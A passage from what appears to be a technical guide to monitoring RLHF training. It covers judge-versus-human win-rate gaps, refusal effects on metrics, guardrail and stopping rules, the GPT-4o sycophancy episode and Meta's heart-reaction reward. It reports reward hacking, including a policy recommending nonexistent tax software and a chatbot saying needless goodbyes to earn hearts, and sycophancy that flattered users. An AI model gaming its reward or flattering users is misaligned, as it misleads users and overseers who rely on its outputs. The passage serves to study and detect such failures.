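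After each round, the developer compares the gap between the judge's win rate and the human win rate with the previous round's gap. Small changes are hard to detect. With 500 separate labels in each round and 75 per cent agreement between the judge and the human raters, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so only a change of more than six points would be statistically significant. Four times as many labels would halve that threshold. Using the same prompts in every round should also help, as long as the policy has not trained on them. A gap that grows by two or three points in each of several rounds deserves attention even if no single change is significant.

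When the gap changes, the developer should stop applying the old correction and collect new labels at the current checkpoint. The judge's results since the last human round are also in doubt, because the gap could have changed at any point since then. Labelling a saved checkpoint from that period can narrow down when it did. Before attributing the change to the judge, the developer should check that the human raters' standards have not shifted, by including repeated comparisons between fixed models in the labelling batches, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

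## Reading the measures together and deciding when to stop

Even when every measure is accurate, a change in one can hide a change in another. Refusals are often the cause because they are short and usually lose comparisons, so a rise in refusals lowers both the average length and the win rate.

### How refusals distort length and win rate

Suppose a developer compares each of two checkpoints with the same baseline on harmless prompts. At both checkpoints, refusals are 40 tokens long and win 10 per cent of their comparisons.

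| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 4% | 10% |
| Win rate on answered prompts | 52% | 56% |
| Average length of answers | 300 tokens | 340 tokens |
| Overall win rate | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Overall average length | 290 tokens | 310 tokens |

The overall win rate rose from 50.3 per cent (0.96 × 52 + 0.04 × 10) to 51.4 per cent (0.90 × 56 + 0.10 × 10). Better answers added 3.6 points (0.90 × 4), but refusing another 6 per cent of prompts subtracted 2.5 points (0.06 × (52 − 10)). Length seems to have grown by 7 per cent, although the answers themselves grew by 13 per cent.

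A developer should therefore report length and win rate for answered prompts alone, alongside the refusal rate and the overall figures. The answered-only figures are open to post-treatment bias, because the two checkpoints answered different prompts. If the earlier checkpoint won only 25 per cent of comparisons on the newly refused prompts, it must have won 53.8 per cent on the prompts that both answered, so the gain on those prompts is 2.2 points instead of 4.

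### What combinations of changes suggest

Several measures together narrow down the cause of a change better than any one of them:

| What changes together | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward and human win rate rise; other measures hold steady | Real improvement | Win rate on each slice |
| Proxy reward rises; human win rate or a held-out reward model's score falls | Reward hacking | Read the answers whose proxy reward rose most |
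| Win rate and length rise; length-controlled win rate is flat | Padding | Have editors shorten a sample of answers |
| Judge's win rate rises; human win rate is flat | Errors shared by the judge and the reward model | New human labels at this checkpoint |
| Human win rate rises; accuracy is flat and raters approve more wrong answers | More persuasive mistakes | Expert raters with more time |
| Over-refusal rises; harmful compliance falls | General shift towards caution | Look for words that the newly refused prompts share |
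| Win rate rises; test accuracy falls | Skill loss or a new answer format | Rescore with a more lenient answer matcher |
| KL divergence rises; all other measures are flat | Drift in something nobody measures | Word-frequency audit and a search for new slices |
| Proxy reward and win rate both fall | Unstable training | Look for repetition and garbled text |

A pattern in the measures can have several possible causes, like the fall in programming scores during DeepSeek's run, so the most useful next check is one whose result would depend on which cause is right.

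### Classifying changes by direction

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, turned this kind of reading into a formal classification. The class of each change between successive checkpoints depends on whether the proxy reward and an automated judge's score rose or fell:

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Optimisation collapse |
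| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation |

A change in only one of the two scores is classed as "mixed or ambiguous". A separate label, "evaluator gaming", applies when a second judge's score moves in the opposite direction to the first's. That name is stronger than the data justify, because two judges can disagree without anyone gaming either of them.

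The experiments used policies about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A Claude model and GPT-4o mini each rated the helpfulness of answers from 1 to 10. Abahana classified changes in the average scores and in those for each of 64 prompts. Under "aggressive" training, which had no KL penalty, 37 of 256 prompt-level changes (14.45 per cent) counted as reward hacking, the highest share in any setting.

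Some individual cases show convincingly that proxy reward can rise while answers get worse. When asked about tax software, one policy first named H&R Block and TurboTax. Two hundred training steps later, it recommended the nonexistent "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its proxy reward rose from −0.38 to −0.20, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

In 3 of 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking even though some individual prompts did. With a KL penalty of 0.03, for example, 12 of 128 prompt-level changes counted as reward hacking, but neither of the two changes in the averages did. Abahana concludes that developers should keep results for individual prompts.

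The totals are less convincing than the tax example. Under aggressive training, the proxy reward and the judge's score both moved in 120 cases:

| | Judge's score rose | Judge's score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy reward fell | 30 | 27 |

The proxy reward rose in 63 of these cases and the judge's score fell in 64. If the two scores had moved independently, we would expect 63 × 64 / 120, or about 34, "reward hacking" cases. The difference between 34 and the observed 37 is well within chance (a chi-squared test gives p = 0.21). The 14.45 per cent therefore isn't evidence that the policy gained reward at the expense of quality. The reward model may have had little connection with quality on these prompts, which would be a problem in itself, or the scores may just have been noisy. Each judge rated each answer only once, and no human raters checked the ratings.

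Noise could also explain the failures that did not show in the averages. With enough prompts, a few will always combine a higher proxy reward with a lower rating. The judges' average ratings moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 changes between checkpoints, close to the half expected by chance. When Abahana ignored movements smaller than 0.1, these disagreements fell from 14 to 1, and the checkpoint changes classed as reward hacking fell from 4 to 0.

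A developer can measure this noise by drawing two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and classifying the differences as if they came from two checkpoints. Any "reward hacking" found this way is due to chance, so when two different checkpoints are compared, only a share clearly above that level deserves attention. The classification also needs a margin below which a movement counts as no change.

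### Guardrails and margins

Companies that test many product changes have rules for using such margins. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule used at Spotify. A success metric is one that the change should improve, and a guardrail metric is one that must not worsen by more than a margin fixed in advance. In the paper's example, a change should increase the minutes of music people play, and podcast minutes are a guardrail because music listening that only replaced podcasts would be no gain. Under Spotify's rule, the recommendation is to release a change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes. Other tests check that no metric has significantly deteriorated and that the experiment ran correctly.

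For a policy, the rule might look like this, with invented margins:

| Measure | Role | Requirement, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Human win rate | Success | Significantly above 50% |
| Over-refusal | Guardrail | Rises by less than 1 point |
| Harmful compliance | Guardrail | Rises by less than 0.5 points |
| Accuracy on checkable tests | Guardrail | Falls by less than 2 points |
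| Median answer length | Guardrail | Rises by less than 15% |

A guardrail passes by a non-inferiority test, which starts from the assumption that the measure has worsened by at least the margin. The checkpoint passes only if the data rule that out. For accuracy, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly passing, the condition is

observed change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

Suppose accuracy has fallen by 0.5 points and the margin is 2 points. If the standard error is 0.7 points, the left side is −1.65 and the checkpoint passes, but if it is 1.0, the left side is −2.15 and the checkpoint fails. A rule that required only "no significant fall" would pass the checkpoint in both cases. The margin rule is Yuan's equivalence test applied only in the harmful direction.

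Adding guardrails does not make a bad checkpoint more likely to pass. If accuracy has truly fallen by more than the margin, the checkpoint has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the accuracy test, and it must still pass the others. Schultzberg (2026) therefore argues in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that corrections for multiple comparisons should count only the success metrics. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, each success metric needs a p-value below 2.5 per cent, instead of about 0.4 per cent if all twelve were counted.

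Each extra guardrail makes it more likely that a good checkpoint will be blocked. If a checkpoint with no real change on any measure has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it will pass all ten only 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising that to at least 80 per cent requires a 98 per cent chance of passing each one. If 9.5 per cent of test results differ between two checkpoints, as in the earlier paired-test example, and the margin is two points, an 80 per cent chance of passing a guardrail requires about 1,470 problems and a 98 per cent chance requires about 3,250. Developers should therefore choose a few important guardrails and test each on enough problems.

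Developers should compare each checkpoint with a fixed model, usually the reference model or the version in use. If they compare it with the previous checkpoint instead, accuracy could fall by half a point 20 times in a row, a total of ten points, without any single fall exceeding a two-point margin.

Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't prove that a measure has worsened, because the sample may just be too small. The confidence interval for the change gives three possible decisions:

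- If the whole interval is inside the margin, training continues.
- If the whole interval is beyond the margin, the developer stops the run and goes back to an earlier checkpoint.
- If the interval includes the margin, the developer collects more data on that measure before deciding.

Stopping because of any one measure does need the same correction for multiple comparisons that is used for slices. Schultzberg similarly distinguishes releasing a product change from abandoning an experiment early.

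### Testing before all the data are in

Testing the human comparisons after each batch and stopping once the result is significant produces too many false positives. If two models are equally good and a developer tests at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent. With 20 batches, it is about 25 per cent.

Group sequential tests allow for this by requiring stronger evidence each time. With five equal batches, the threshold in one standard version is a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every test, instead of 1.96. According to Schultzberg, Spotify uses group sequential tests almost exclusively. He notes that having several metrics complicates these tests, because one metric may have half its data when another has nearly all of it. Giving each metric its own share of the permitted error solves this, because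 each can then be tested on its own schedule. The simplest alternative is to fix the number of comparisons in advance and test once at the end.

### Stopping after successive declines

Those methods apply to one checkpoint while its data accumulate. A developer also needs to decide when a series of checkpoints has passed its peak. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for computing platforms that train models for many customers. After each evaluation, the platform compares the model's score on outside tests with its previous score. After k successive declines (k = 2 by default), it ends the run, frees the processors and keeps the best checkpoint. A score that holds steady or rises resets the count.

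The rule was tested only in simulation. In 60 per cent of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept improving to the end. The rule stopped 99.3 per cent of the declining runs and only 1.5 per cent of the improving ones. Stopping every run 65 per cent of the way through wrongly ended 64.5 per cent of the improving runs. Another rule, which waited for the training loss to level off, stopped only 38.3 per cent of the declining ones.

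The rule performed worse when evaluations were noisier. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.12 on the simulator's quality scale, the share of declining runs that the rule caught fell from 100 to 69.6 per cent, and the share of healthy runs that raised false alarms rose from zero to 14 per cent.

The low rate of false alarms depends heavily on the assumption that healthy runs keep improving. Many real runs level off, and then changes in the score are mostly noise. If quality is flat and the noise in each score is independent, every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Three successive declines require four scores in descending order, which has a probability of

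1 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1/24

Thirty evaluations contain 27 sets of four successive scores, so even with k = 3 the expected number of false alarms is 27/24, or about one.

The default of k = 2 does worse. In the simulation, the platform evaluated RLHF runs every 15 per cent of the run, giving six evaluations before the end. On a flat run, six scores have a 52 per cent chance of including two successive declines. Stopping a flat run does little harm if the best checkpoint is kept, but treating the alarm as evidence of reward hacking would be a mistake.

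A larger k reduces false alarms but can make the rule useless. With k = 4, the rule stopped only 2 of the 200 simulated jobs, and with k = 5 it stopped none, because too few evaluations remained after the peak. Evaluating every 5 per cent of the way through a job with k = 2 saved 24 per cent of the planned computing time, compared with 10 per cent at the default interval. But more evaluations give noise more chances to stop a flat run.

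The rule also counts declines without regard to their size. If quality falls by half a point between evaluations and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the score will fall only 59 per cent of the time. Every apparent rise resets the count, so a long, slow decline can go unnoticed. A better rule would compare the average of the last three scores with the average of three earlier ones. With the same noise, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a fall of three points would be good evidence of a decline. The developer can then have people compare the current checkpoint directly with the earlier one before abandoning the run.

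Zhang and colleagues say the most important missing test is to apply their rule to records of real training. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, tried their outlier-based stopping rule on a real training run.

Meta uses a different stopping rule, based on the results of releasing a model it had optimised too far. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before each release, Meta used reward models to compare the new version's answers with the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons on prompts from users. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent on users' prompts but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test of version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent.

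Meta responded by treating a very high score as a warning. It now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60 per cent and tries to stay below 65. The next three versions stayed below that limit, and engagement rose again. One bad release among eight is little evidence for a limit of exactly 65 per cent. The gap between users' and testers' prompts may have been the more informative signal. Engagement is also a questionable measure of quality, because people may spend longer with a model that flatters them.

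### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable), although the update had passed most of the company's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the decision to release it in unusual detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

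Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence. Offline tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but its release process had no test for it.

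The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers felt uneasy. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

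In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that the policy then overoptimised it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed how it turned the feedback into a reward. Lambert says OpenAI released the update because researchers habitually trust what they can measure over an impression. He adds that a model has so many measurable features that researchers can easily believe their measurements are complete.

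The A/B test was also less independent than it seemed. OpenAI says its measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same feedback that the new reward encouraged the model to seek. A model trained to win users' approval should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better. The offline tests were more independent, but none measured sycophancy. Only the testers' impressions were both independent of the new reward and sensitive to sycophancy.

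After the rollback, OpenAI began treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making up facts) as possible reasons to block a release, even if it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results are good. It also started adding sycophancy tests to the release process, said it would give testers' judgement more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

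These changes address the failure that OpenAI described, but its account omits how many testers were uneasy and how large the A/B gain was. Testers may often dislike a harmless change in tone, so letting any vague concern block a release would stop many good models. A more workable rule would be to turn each concern into a specific test before release. For this update, that could have been the flattery test in which users state opposite opinions.

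A similar experiment at Meta did produce detailed figures. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on Meta AI's users:

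| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in response length | – | +1% | −2% |

People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said "bye" in several successive replies to a user who had given no sign of leaving. Only about one response in 1,000 initially received a heart, so a 28 per cent increase means 280 extra hearts per million responses, while about 21,000 more responses per million contained "bye". Length hardly changed, so a developer who watched only length and user reactions would have judged the optimisation a clear success.

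The Love reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for declining a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract their effect.

### How a monitor becomes a target

Before training against the Love reward, Han and colleagues checked it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions, and they suggested using it, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. But nobody had optimised those versions for Love reactions. After training, a higher score still meant more Love reactions, though some of the extra ones came from needless goodbyes.

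A measure can lose its value even if it never enters the reward, because choosing the checkpoint with the best score is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and picks the one with the highest win rate from an automated judge. Three things make these win rates differ, and for simplicity they vary independently and follow bell curves:

| Source of differences between checkpoints | Standard deviation | Expected share of the winner's lead |
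|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 point | 0.8 points |
| Chance | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| The judge's taste, such as a liking for confident answers | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

On average, the chosen checkpoint will appear about four points better than the average checkpoint, but only 0.8 points of that lead will be real. Repeating the comparison with new prompts removes the part due to chance and leaves a lead of 2.5 points, of which 1.7 still come from the judge's taste.

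Developers repeatedly use the same tests to choose the learning rate, the KL penalty, the training data and the next reward model, and each choice favours whatever the tests overrate. The effect of one choice may be small, but it carries over into the next model if that model starts from the chosen checkpoint or learns from that checkpoint's answers.

The developer should therefore keep at least one measure out of these choices. The developer trains on the proxy reward and uses the automated judge, length, refusal rates and routine tests to follow the run and choose a candidate. The developer then uses the held-back measure to accept or reject that candidate, but should not use it to rank several candidates, because that would make it another selection measure.

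New prompts are not enough if the held-back measure has the same biases as the others. At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained the policy against a reward model that scores one answer at a time, and evaluated it partly with another that compares two answers. They also kept the evaluation prompts separate from the training prompts. But both reward models started from the same language model and were trained on the same preference data, so they probably share many errors. Experts who have not rated earlier checkpoints, and who talk freely with the model as well as comparing answers, would be more independent.

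If the candidate fails, the developer learns something about the held-back measure, and the next candidate may pass only because it suits that measure better. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad candidate will pass by chance. If each bad candidate has a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 40 per cent of the time. The developer should therefore record every use of the held-back measure, and replace its prompts and raters after a few failures.
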